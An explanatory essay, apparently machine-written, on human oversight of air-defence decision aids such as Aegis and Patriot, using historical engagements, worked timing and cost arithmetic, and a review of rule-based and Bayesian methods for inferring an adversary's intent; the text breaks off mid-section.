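# Human oversight of AI decision aids in fast military operations, and whether machines can infer an adversary's intent

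## What decision aids do in a fast encounter

Military decision aids are programs that give a person information, a ranking, a prediction or a recommendation and leave the decision to that person. Air-defence crews have used them since the 1980s, because an incoming missile leaves too little time to plot its course and identify its type by hand. Newer aids sort surveillance imagery, rank targets or help draft plans, and some researchers hope software will predict what an opponent will do next. All of these aids raise the questions of whether a person with seconds to approve a machine's proposal still controls the outcome, and whether anyone, with or without software, can work out in that time what an adversary is trying to do. Most of the evidence comes from air and missile defence, where crews have the least time to decide and the records are best.

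People in the field often call the crew and the software a human–machine team, meaning that they share one task and each does part of the sensing, judging or acting. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, list four elements of such a team: the humans, the machines, their interactions, and the interfaces (displays and controls) they interact through. They also want the term to cover software with no physical form, as well as drones and robots. By that definition, warships have had human–machine teams for about forty years.

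### One missile, step by step

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri was shelling the coast of Kuwait. At about 4:52 a.m., Iraqi forces ashore fired two Silkworm anti-ship cruise missiles. Parken (2023) recounts in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* that the crew of an American A-6 attack aircraft saw the two plumes. One missile soon fell into the sea, and the other flew on towards Missouri.

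The British destroyer HMS Gloucester, which was escorting the battleship, detected on radar a fast contact leaving the coastline 21 miles to the west. According to the official British despatch, printed in The Gazette, the Operations Room team took less than a minute to judge that the contact was a Silkworm and a direct threat to allied ships, and to fire two Sea Dart surface-to-air missiles, which destroyed it. A Royal Navy commander told reporters at the time that the ship fired the Sea Darts less than 50 seconds after detection, according to an Associated Press report reproduced on the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island.

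At least seven steps took place in that minute: detecting, tracking, identifying, assessing the threat, proposing a response, approving it and firing. An eighth, checking the result, came afterwards. The despatch credits the team as a whole, so Aegis, the system that links an American warship's sensors to its weapons, is a better guide to who does what. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its modes alongside those of Patriot, the US Army's land-based counterpart.

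Radar and its software do most of the detecting, and much of that work is discarding clutter. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, that long lines appear on the display, look like something racing at the ship at 780 knots, and vanish. Aegis crews can switch on a rule, which the Navy calls a "doctrine," that removes anything matching preset criteria for clutter from the display. They have to tune the system to the local sand, temperature and atmosphere. The captain worried that crews discard clutter so routinely that they could mistake a missile for clutter and discard it too.

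Radar returns that pass the filter become tracks. A track is a sensor system's record of one moving object, with its position, speed, height and assigned identity. Software builds it by joining each radar return to the one before, and sometimes joins the wrong ones. The captain said that if a drone flies at the same bearing and range as a friendly jet but lower, the radar system or the sailors watching it may swap the two tracks, giving each object the other's label. Crews therefore "hook and look", which means they select a track, verify it and query it again. He called this hard with a couple of aircraft in the sky, and very, very hard with fifteen aircraft plus missiles and drones.

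To identify a track, an Aegis sailor weighs its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to identification friend or foe (IFF), and labels it friend, unknown or hostile. IFF is a radio query that cooperating aircraft answer with a code. Silence is ambiguous because the aircraft may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken transponder, or the ship's own equipment may be at fault. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns of this ambiguity and advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. If time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Silence that would otherwise be a reason to investigate therefore becomes a reason to shoot when time is short. Aegis can also label tracks itself if the crew activates the doctrine for it.

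The next step is threat assessment, which means judging how dangerous a track is from its identity, capability, behaviour and presumed intent. In the Aegis mode called Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's interceptor), the software identifies threatening tracks and notifies the crew, who then engage by hand. Patriot's semiautomatic mode also ranks threats by priority. These are narrow proposals, roughly "shoot this one", and the crew may know things that affect the decision. Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, reported the checks that Commander Jeremy Robertson's crew ran when Houthi forces in Yemen fired ballistic missiles. They checked whether the missile was inbound, whether their weapons could reach it, and whether any sailor was on the open deck. Robertson estimated that the whole process took nine to 20 seconds. His crew also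 worked out that some targets were predictable enough for the ship's five-inch gun, which saved some of the ship's limited supply of interceptors.

The watch team, 10 to 20 sailors under a tactical action officer, gives approval. After launch, the system guides the interceptor to its target.

Somebody then has to establish what happened, and for the missile Gloucester engaged, this is still a little unclear. According to a painting caption in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, flares and chaff (clouds of radar-reflecting material) confused the missile's guidance, and it crossed close behind Missouri before Gloucester shot it down. The British despatch doesn't mention the decoys. The accounts could both be true if Gloucester's crew fired while the missile was still approaching and the Sea Dart hit it after it had passed. In that case Gloucester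 did shoot the missile down, but the decoys may have saved the battleship.

### Four functions, automated separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. An Aegis crew, for example, can leave identification to the software while keeping full control of firing. Engineers used to rank automated systems on a single ten-level scale, from "the human does everything" to "the computer ignores the human", which can't describe that combination.

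The steps of an engagement fit the scheme fairly well. Detecting and tracking acquire information, identification and threat assessment analyse it, proposing and approving belong to choice, and firing is action. Checking the result starts the cycle again. Three kinds of system then look quite different from one another:

| System | Acquiring | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
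| Close-in gun (Phalanx, set to auto-engage) | Software | Software | Software, once the crew has set the mode | Software |
| Area air defence (Aegis, Patriot) | Mostly software; crew tunes it | Crew or software, depending on mode | Crew approves, or software chooses and crew may halt it | Software guides the missile |
| Planning aid | Software sifts imagery and data | Software tags and links; analysts interpret | Software suggests; people choose | People |

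Phalanx is a radar-directed 20 mm gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles. In manual mode it tracks targets and sounds an alarm but does not fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, and 37 sailors died. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that a lookout's sighting gave him only a few seconds, and that the crew was still switching the gun from manual to automatic. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* were troubled that the crew had reported no alarm, so the gun's mode may not fully explain the failure. People also failed at the acquiring stage. In the U.S. Naval Institute account, a lookout reported an inbound missile to the combat information center, but nobody there passed the report to the tactical action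 officer.

The opposite failure happened on the afternoon after Gloucester's interception. Iraqi troops had dynamited an oil well ashore, and sailors on another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned that a missile was probably on its way. Missouri's crew fired chaff. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, set to auto-engage, locked on to the chaff and fired, hitting Missouri with 20 mm rounds. The Navy described the damage as superficial. The two incidents show a risk in each setting, but they can't establish which is safer.

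Planning aids are at the other end, where nothing moves until people issue orders. Nurkin and Siegel describe Project Maven, an American program whose software detects, tags and follows objects of interest in imagery and other intelligence, so that analysts know where to look first. They also describe tools that recommend a weapon for a given target, and wargames at a Marine Corps school in which planners used language models to refine possible courses of action (plans that specify which forces do what, where and when). Nurkin and Siegel want the Pentagon to adopt more of these aids, and their examples are better evidence of what the aids are for than of how well they work.

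Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. This warning applies to all three rows of the table. For example, a sailor who used to identify tracks now checks the labels that software has put on them.

### Consent and veto

In the third function, choosing, the most important design decision is whether the system waits for a person's approval (consent) or acts unless a person stops it in time (veto). Aegis offers both. Its Auto SM mode works by consent, while Auto-Special fires on its own at anything that meets set parameters unless a sailor halts the engagement. Patriot has the same two options under other names.

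Consent and veto lead to different outcomes when the crew does nothing because it is distracted, overloaded or unsure. Under consent, no missile is launched, so a real threat could kill the crew. Under veto, the missile launches anyway and could kill people who posed no threat.

Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A person "in the loop" must consent before the system acts, a person "on the loop" can veto its actions, and a person "out of the loop" can do neither once the system is running, though somebody set its limits beforehand. These phrases are useful, but people use them loosely. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) defines meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs, either at the point of decision "or through upstream design authority". Under that last clause,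 an engineer who set the firing parameters a year earlier could count as meaningfully involved. Annett and Giordano acknowledge the problem. In their five-level scheme, human judgement moves upstream as autonomy rises, and deliberation at the moment of action disappears. "Consent" and "veto" are harder to use loosely because they describe what a particular person can do about a particular shot.

They leave open whether that person has the time or information to use the power well. In some of the mistaken Patriot engagements of 2003, a human operator had to consent before the system fired and did so, but the system had misidentified the track.

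### Identity, capability, movement and intent

The former destroyer captain gave Ziezulewicz the example of an unknown track at 10,000 feet, heading toward the American aircraft carrier at 340 knots. The captain's first thought would be that it was an F/A-18, one of the carrier's own fighters.

That is a guess about identity, or who or what the aircraft is. Capability is what the aircraft could do. An F/A-18 can carry weapons that would badly damage a ship, whoever is flying it. Movement is where the aircraft will go next, and a computer can forecast that from little more than the track. At 340 knots the aircraft covers nearly six nautical miles a minute, so if the pilot holds course, the software can calculate when it will reach the carrier. Intent is what the pilot is trying to do. A friendly pilot coming home to land flies towards the carrier. So does an enemy pilot on an attack run, and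 so might one who plans to turn away at the last moment to see how the defenders react. Even a forecast of movement that was accurate to the second would not show which of these the pilot intended.

Claims that software can "predict the enemy" often concern only movement, which is easier to predict than intent. Physics limits how sharply an aircraft can turn, and a minute later the radar shows whether the forecast was right. No sensor measures intent, and the outcome may not reveal it either, since a pilot who turned away may have been bluffing or may have lost his nerve.

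The distinction hardly matters for some objects. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that the response to a missile coming out of Yemen at missile speed is simply to shoot it, whereas drones "just act like airplanes, and the problem is airplanes can be good or bad". Once Gloucester's team knew the contact was a Silkworm missile heading for allied ships, its purpose was clear.

The Iraqis on the shore had the harder task of inferring intent. Missouri's bombardment was part of a feint, a movement meant to mislead an opponent about one's intentions. A U.S. Navy history describes the ship's fire on Faylaka Island, shortly before the ground offensive, as a display to convince Iraqi troops that a seaborne invasion was at hand. No invasion followed. An Iraqi observer could have known exactly which ship it was, what its guns could do and where it was heading, and still have wrongly concluded that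 an invasion was coming.

### Trusting the aid too much or too little

Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. In severe cases, according to Kahn and colleagues, people side with the system even when contradictory evidence is in front of them.

The bias leads people to act on bad advice (an error of commission), as when an officer approves a shot because software has wrongly labelled a track hostile. It also leads them to fail to act without a prompt (an error of omission), as when a crew overlooks a missile because no alert sounded.

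In algorithm aversion, by contrast, a person rejects algorithmic advice that is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues more loosely describe the Aegis crew that shot down an airliner in 1988 as having "a bias against the automation".

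## When a person can still change the outcome

Whether a crew works by consent or by veto, its power over a shot runs out. The decision window is the time between having enough information to judge and the last moment at which a decision can still take effect. In missile defence, simple arithmetic gives a rough figure, because the machines use up a fairly fixed amount of time and the people get whatever is left:

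*decision window = time for the missile to reach the last acceptable interception point − time to detect and track it − time to launch − flight time of the interceptor*

### How long the window lasts

Suppose a ship's radar is 20 m above the sea and an anti-ship missile approaches at a height of 15 m. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 34 km away. In a standard approximation, which accounts for how air bends radar waves, this distance in kilometres is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres, or 4.12 × (4.47 + 3.87).

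This example also assumes that the software takes 10 s to form a track, the launcher takes 5 s to fire after the order, and the interceptor averages 900 m/s. It assumes, optimistically, that the radar detects the missile the instant it clears the horizon. The crew wants to intercept the missile at least 5 km away so that the wreckage falls short of the ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
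|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to 5 km | 98 s | 33 s |
| Forming a track | −10 s | −10 s |
| Launching | −5 s | −5 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | −6 s | −6 s |
| Decision window | 77 s | 12 s |
| Share per target, if one person judges eight in turn | 9.7 s | 1.5 s |

The faster missile flies at three times the speed of the slower one but leaves a person less than a sixth of the time to act, because the machines take 21 seconds in both cases. Missiles that fly lower also leave much less time. At a height of 5 m, a missile comes over the horizon at about 28 km, and the time left falls to 55 s for the slower missile and just under 5 s for the faster one.

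Engineers can recover some of this time. Doubling the interceptor's speed adds less than 3 s, while raising the radar to 80 m lengthens the fast missile's window from 12 s to about 33 s. Boord and Hoffman's engineering text, *Missile Defense Problem*, notes that quadrupling a radar's height doubles the distance to its horizon, but that ships have limited room to raise one. In one of their examples, the defender takes 10 s to react to a missile 56 km away. An interceptor flying at Mach 1 would meet the missile about 26 km away if the missile also flies at Mach 1, and about 11 km away if the missile flies at Mach 3.

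Dividing the window by eight makes the ship's position look better than it is. Boord and Hoffman note that launchers usually fire one missile at a time, and in their example the second shot follows 5 s after the first. At that spacing, a ship facing eight of the fast missiles could launch only three interceptors in time, even if nobody had to approve them.

The example is consistent with what navies report. A US Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, gives less than a minute between detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it. HMS Gloucester's crew reportedly fired less than 50 seconds after detection.

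A crew can also run out of time to act before it notices that an attack has begun. According to a timeline of the attack on USS Stark on the history blog Station HYPO, the Iraqi pilot launched the first Exocet missile from 22.5 nautical miles, two minutes before impact. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact.

### When a second look is worth having

Even if there is time for a person to review the aid's recommendation, the review may do more harm than good, because reviewers also stop shots that they should have allowed. Let *e* be the share of the aid's firing recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, *v* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly vetoes, and *D* the cost of the delay. The net benefit of review, per recommendation, is then:

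*e·c·(cost of a wrong shot) − (1 − e)·v·(cost of a missed threat) − D*

Suppose a decision aid makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, and the delay from reviewing them does no harm. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong (e) and the reviewer stops half of those (c), review prevents 25 wrong shots. If the reviewer also blocks 5% of the 950 correct recommendations (v), about 48 threats are missed. Review is then worthwhile only if a wrong shot does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a missed threat. A captain might accept that trade-off when airliners are nearby, but not when missiles are already in the air.

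These rates are made up for illustration, though psychologists have measured real catch rates in the laboratory. The reviewer's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones matters most. A reviewer who vetoed 5% of recommendations at random would be worth having only if a wrong shot were at least 19 times as bad as a missed threat.

The aid's error rate also depends on how many of the tracks are hostile. Suppose software recommends firing on 95% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. If half of the tracks are hostile, about 1% of its recommendations to fire are wrong. If one track in a hundred is hostile, the same software is wrong in about 51% of them. With the same reviewer as before, the break-even ratio drops from about 9.5 to about 0.1, so review is worth far more on a tense peacetime patrol than during a missile raid. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*,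 Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a related expected-value rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their rule also requires the prior probability of a failure, along with the error rates and costs.

Delay has very little effect at first and then a large one. Against the 300 m/s missile, a crew that decides within about 63 s has time to fire, see a miss and fire again. If it decides between 63 and 77 s, it has time for only one shot, and after that it has time for none. Against the 900 m/s missile, the crew never has time to see a miss and fire again, even if approval is instant.

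The formula leaves out errors of omission, because a threat that the aid never flags produces no recommendation to review.

### People who only monitor

Whether a reviewer catches errors depends largely on the knowledge and skills the reviewer had before the window opened. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation tends to erode both. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She starts from a common arrangement in which the designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves a person to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

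Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may be no better than an inexperienced one, and will have to take control when the process is behaving oddly and needs better handling than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. The first generation of monitors can rely on what they learned as manual operators, but later generations won't have that experience.

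To take over, a person also needs an up-to-date picture of the situation, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The longest window in the example above is 77 s, much shorter than that, and someone who has to act at once without such preparation acts on minimal information.

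Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge also calls the human monitor's job "an impossible task" when a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The monitor can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

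Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and none of it concerns weapons. The closest military match is Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on and off with the Patriot system for more than 35 years. He recalls a general asking, after Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, how to establish vigilance after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about over-reliance on automation, so he had a stake in being right. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require of the crew.

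Bainbridge's remedies included regular hands-on control, practice on realistic simulators, and displays that show what result the computer is set to achieve. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she saw no useful role for a person, so the automatic response has to be reliable. If engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. A navy can't follow that last piece of advice in full, because its enemies build the missiles it has to defend against.

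### Before and after the approval

Approval is one of several points at which people can affect whom a system shoots at. At the earlier points, they have more time to think but less information about the particular target.

| Point of intervention | Time available | What people can know | What they can't know yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Years | Error rates on test cases; how the software trades missed threats against wrong shots | Where, and against whom, crews will use it |
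| Rules and geographic limits | Days or hours | The region, airline routes, the enemy's known weapons | Which tracks will appear |
| Choice of mode | Hours or minutes | Current warnings, how crowded the sky is, how tired the crew is | What the next track will be |
| Approval | Seconds to minutes | This track's speed, height, course and IFF response | Often its identity, usually its intent |
| Abort after launch | Seconds | Anything new, such as a late IFF reply or a turn | What an interception would have hit |
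| Stopping further fire | Until the next shot | The result of the last shot, if anyone can establish it | Whether the next track repeats the error |

In Patriot, according to Hawley, the operator can abort an interceptor in flight. If a ship in the worked example had that option, a crew that fired on the 300 m/s missile as soon as it had a track would have about 25 s to change its mind while the interceptor was in flight, compared with about 6 s for a crew that deliberated until the last moment. Firing early and continuing to check may therefore leave more total time for judgement than waiting, though it would waste some interceptors.

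A crew can also add a point of intervention that the designers didn't provide, but this can fail. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode has few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence the engagement. After the first friendly aircraft was shot down in 2003, commanders left the system in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, apparently to give themselves a second look. Then a false missile track appeared. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired an interceptor, which destroyed a US Navy F-18.

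The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, responded by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, and that the new rule therefore in effect removed Patriot from combat.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, proposes spreading human authority over the whole sequence and shifting it as tempo and the risk of escalation change. People would approve individual actions at some moments and supervise at others, while shaping the system's thresholds and aims throughout. This is sensible as a general principle, but the F-18 shows why the details matter, because the crew has to know where authority lies every time it shifts.

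### Does control lie mainly in the design?

If the approval step is so constrained, perhaps the real control belongs at an earlier stage. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues for this in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Any system, human or automated, has to balance missed threats against wrongful shots. Santoro holds that commanders and designers should set that balance in advance, in line with doctrine, law and the rules of engagement, because individuals under pressure will set it inconsistently. Operators would still watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong, such as a gradual change in what it engages, but they would not be the main safeguard on each shot.

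In Santoro's example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. He argues that if contextual cues, such as how the van moves and whether that is normal for the area, are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle put them into a model. This challenges the usual view that only a person on the spot can read the context. He answers the objection that combat is too novel for any model by arguing that one exhausted operator is unlikely to do better in a situation too strange for software trained on extensive data.

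This argument is good when the operator and the software see the same things. A sailor with 1.5 s and a display showing the aid's own conclusions has little to add. But Santoro assumes that the person has no more information than the system, which is often false. A soldier may have heard that morning that a baker in the next village drives a white van. No designer could have put that in the model, and the soldier needs no special intuition to use it. In the formula, independent information raises the catch rate without raising the rate of wrongful vetoes.

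Designers also make errors, which Bainbridge listed as a major source of operating problems. She added that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on her paper, designers try to remove variability from human performance, but that variability is an asset that most of their solutions rely on.

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more cluttered and it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army knew the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when it first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use the mode. After the mode seemed to work against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, the Army dropped that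 restriction and came to rely on it.

Santoro proposes catching such problems by watching for drift, which requires enough engagements to reveal a pattern. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Both aircraft would have been lost before a monitor could have been confident of a pattern. This kind of monitoring is better suited to software that proposes hundreds of targets than to air defence.

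Santoro is right that approval under extreme time pressure can't be the main safeguard, but it doesn't follow that design can be. The middle rows of the table deserve more attention than either side gives them, because someone choosing a mode an hour before an attack knows far more about the situation than the designer did and has far more time than the person at the console will have.

### A five-second minimum

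In 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on Congress to pass a law guaranteeing people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Current US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum time. Commanders could waive the five seconds if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* lists the exemptions, which include vehicle systems that stop anti-tank rockets, guns that shoot down mortar rounds, and "other inbound intercepts". As a check at the design stage, the group also wants suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before they can win a contract.

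The number five comes mostly from research on drivers. The group argues that people need at least about 3 s to form even a minimal grasp of a situation, and that extra time helps less after about 7 s. It cites *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), in which 34 people watched animated clips, 1 to 20 s long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan view and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Errors in placing the cars levelled off with clips of 7 to 12 s, but errors in judging relative speed were still falling at 20 s.

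On that evidence, five seconds is too short to understand the scene well, even for participants who didn't have to decide anything. Lu and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which drivers needed at least 8 s of warning to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as drivers already in control. An air-defence operator has some advantages over these drivers, since the display gives a track's speed as a number, but must judge what the object is as well as where it is. The group describes five seconds as a minimum, though, and accepts that people also need training and good displays.

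The paper's case for an upper limit is weaker. It cites research in which position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made it harder to tell friend from foe. That research concerns stale data, so it doesn't show that ten seconds of thinking does any harm.

In the worked example, a five-second review fits easily into the 77 s window, and eight in a row would take 40 s. The 12 s window has room for two reviews but not three. If the fast missile flies at 5 m, there isn't time for even one. The exemption for inbound missiles rightly removes these impossible cases.

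The remaining cases mostly involve people, vehicles, ships and aircraft, and for these the minimum time is often too short to matter. The unknown track at 10,000 feet and 340 knots would come over the horizon of a radar mounted 20 m high at a distance of about 246 km. If the radar could detect it at that range, the crew would have more than twenty minutes before the aircraft arrived.

The law's wording also leaves a gap. It requires five seconds to pass between a recommendation and the engagement it authorises, but it lets these periods overlap. If eight recommendations appear together, a person could comply with the law while giving each target 0.6 s. A rule meant to secure attention would have to limit how many targets one person reviews at a time.

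A more serious flaw is that the exemption depends on how the system classifies the target. The group's main example is the British Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003. The group says less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact, and concedes that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have been enough. But Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and it fired on the F-18 after reporting a ballistic missile that wasn't there. Both engagements would have counted as inbound intercepts, so the five-second rule wouldn't have applied to either. Congress could require independent confirmation that an object is a missile before the exemption applies, but that confirmation would also take time.

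## How intent can be inferred from behaviour, in theory

A crew that has identified an incoming missile knows its purpose, but the crew has to infer what the people in an aircraft, ship or vehicle mean to do. *Knowledge Acquisition for Adversary Course of Action Prediction Models* (Brown, Santos and Bell, 2002) uses a military definition in which intent has four parts: the end state a commander wants, the reason for wanting it, the means of getting it, and how firmly the commander is committed to it. At best, a radar shows some of the means. The crew has to infer the rest from behaviour, and researchers have developed four main ways of doing this.

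| Method | Inputs | Output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that score cues | Speed, height, heading, IFF reply, type of aircraft | A threat level, or a label such as "hostile" | Experts know what each cue means, and it will mean the same next time |
| Bayesian updating | Possible intentions, a starting probability for each, and how often each produces each cue | A probability for every intention on the list | The list is complete and the frequencies are right |
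| Plan recognition | Observed actions, possible goals, and what each action costs the actor | A probability for every goal | The opponent pursues goals fairly efficiently |
| Game-theoretic search | Each side's possible moves, and what each side values | The opponent's best next moves, and the best replies | The opponent wants what the model assumes, and plays well |

### Rules that score cues

In *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (2017), Lloyd Hammond of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group reviews methods for ranking threats to a warship. He says intent is harder to assess than capability or proximity. His cues for an aircraft's intent include the political climate, its reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, its speed and heading, whether its recent manoeuvres fit expectations, and whether its fire-control radar,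 which aims weapons, is on.

In a rule-based system, experts turn cues like these into if-then rules. In one of Hammond's examples, an aircraft that has no flight plan and makes no evasive manoeuvre gets threat level 3. The software checks the rules and returns a level almost instantly, and an officer can look up the rule that produced it. But Hammond considers such rules unsatisfactory for anything beyond simple assessments, because sensor data are often uncertain or incomplete and a yes-or-no rule can't allow for that.

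Fuzzy rules allow an aircraft to be partly "close" and partly "far". *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) describes a fuzzy system for air defence with six inputs. Five have three levels each, and the sixth, the aircraft's intent, has five classes, including reconnaissance and strike. That allows 3⁵ × 5 = 1,215 rules. The designers write a few, and the software interpolates the rest. Because intent is an input, someone has to work it out before the system can produce a score.

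*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes software designed to infer intent. The software uses three rules from fighter pilots' doctrine: the other aircraft is getting closer, its nose points towards one's own aircraft, and if it is behind, it is flying in roughly the same direction. For each second of flight, the software calculates how much of the time each rule held. It combines this with an estimate of the aircraft's type and labels the aircraft hostile, suspicious or non-hostile.

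Bhutia and colleagues report 93% accuracy in inferring intent on simulated flights. But the simulation counts a stretch of flight as an attack if the aircraft points at one's own aircraft and closes on it, which is nearly what the rules test for. The high score therefore mainly shows that the software can recover a geometric definition of an attack. A friendly fighter joining formation from behind would satisfy all three rules.

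### Updating a list of possible intentions

Bayesian updating makes the uncertainty explicit. The crew starts with a probability for each possible intention and revises it after each observation. With only two possibilities, attack and harmless, the revision is one multiplication:

*new odds of attack = old odds of attack × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the aircraft is attacking than if it is harmless. Suppose one unknown aircraft in a hundred is attacking, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. The crew then observes three cues. The frequencies below are invented.

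| Cue | Attackers that show it | Harmless aircraft that show it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1% |
| Closing and descending | 80% | 20% | 4 | 3.9% |
| No answer on the radio | 60% | 20% | 3 | 10.8% |
| Off the air route | 60% | 30% | 2 | 19.5% |

The three ratios multiply to 24, so the odds of an attack become 24 to 99, a probability of about 20%. About four in five aircraft that behave this way are therefore harmless, even though each cue makes an attack more likely.

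The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The same cues would give 73% if one unknown aircraft in ten were attacking, and 2.3% if one in a thousand were. Attacks are rare and depend on politics, so nobody has good frequencies on which to base that figure. Yet it can largely determine the answer, as it does in Hammond's own worked example. His tables already imply a 65% chance of hostile intent, and his calculation, which is correct, ends with a 66% probability that the target is a threat.

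Multiplying the ratios is also correct only if the cues are independent, meaning that one cue doesn't make another more likely among harmless aircraft or among attackers. Suppose an electrical fault can disable both an aircraft's radio and its navigation. Harmless aircraft that don't answer will then often be off the air route too. If 60% of them are, the same share as among attackers, being off the route gives the crew no further evidence once an aircraft has failed to answer. The ratio for that cue is then 1 instead of 2, and the chance of attack falls from about 20% to about 11%. If 90% of them are, the ratio drops below 1 and the chance falls to 7.5%, because being off the route is then mild evidence of a fault.

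Hammond prefers Dempster–Shafer theory, a relative of probability theory in which some belief can stay uncommitted. Suppose an officer is between 70% and 90% confident that an aircraft with its fire-control radar on will release a weapon. Hammond's method assigns 0.7 to release, 0.1 to no release and 0.2 to "don't know". Bhutia and colleagues use the same theory because bombers and airliners look alike in their data, so the software can assign belief to "bomber or airliner" without choosing between them. This shows the officer more of the uncertainty, but the officer still has to act. The usual conversion back to probabilities divides the uncommitted belief equally between the two outcomes, so Hammond's 0.7 becomes an 80% chance of release.

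### When the probability is high enough to fire

Let *p* be the chance of attack, *W* the cost of a wrong shot at a harmless aircraft and *M* the cost of a missed attack. If the crew fires, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*, and if it holds fire, the expected cost is *pM*. Firing is the better choice when:

*p > W ÷ (W + M)*

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and a crew facing a 20% chance of attack should hold its fire. At the 19.5% in the table, firing makes sense only if a missed attack is more than about 4.1 times as bad as a wrong shot. At 10.8%, the figure after allowing for the electrical fault, a missed attack would have to be more than 8.25 times as bad. Whether the crew should shoot can therefore depend on whether two cues share a cause.

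The formula assumes that the interceptor always works and that the crew can only fire or hold. With more time, the crew can issue another warning, send a fighter to look, or turn the ship, and any of these may be better than firing or holding. Someone also has to choose *W* and *M*, and sensor data can't determine how many sailors' lives a captain may risk to avoid killing airline passengers.

### Which goal would make the actions sensible

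Somebody had to fill in the Bayesian table with how often attackers and harmless pilots behave in each way. Plan recognition derives such figures from what a sensible pilot would do. Early versions compared the observed actions with a library of known plans. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), this fails when the actor uses a plan that cannot be built from the library.

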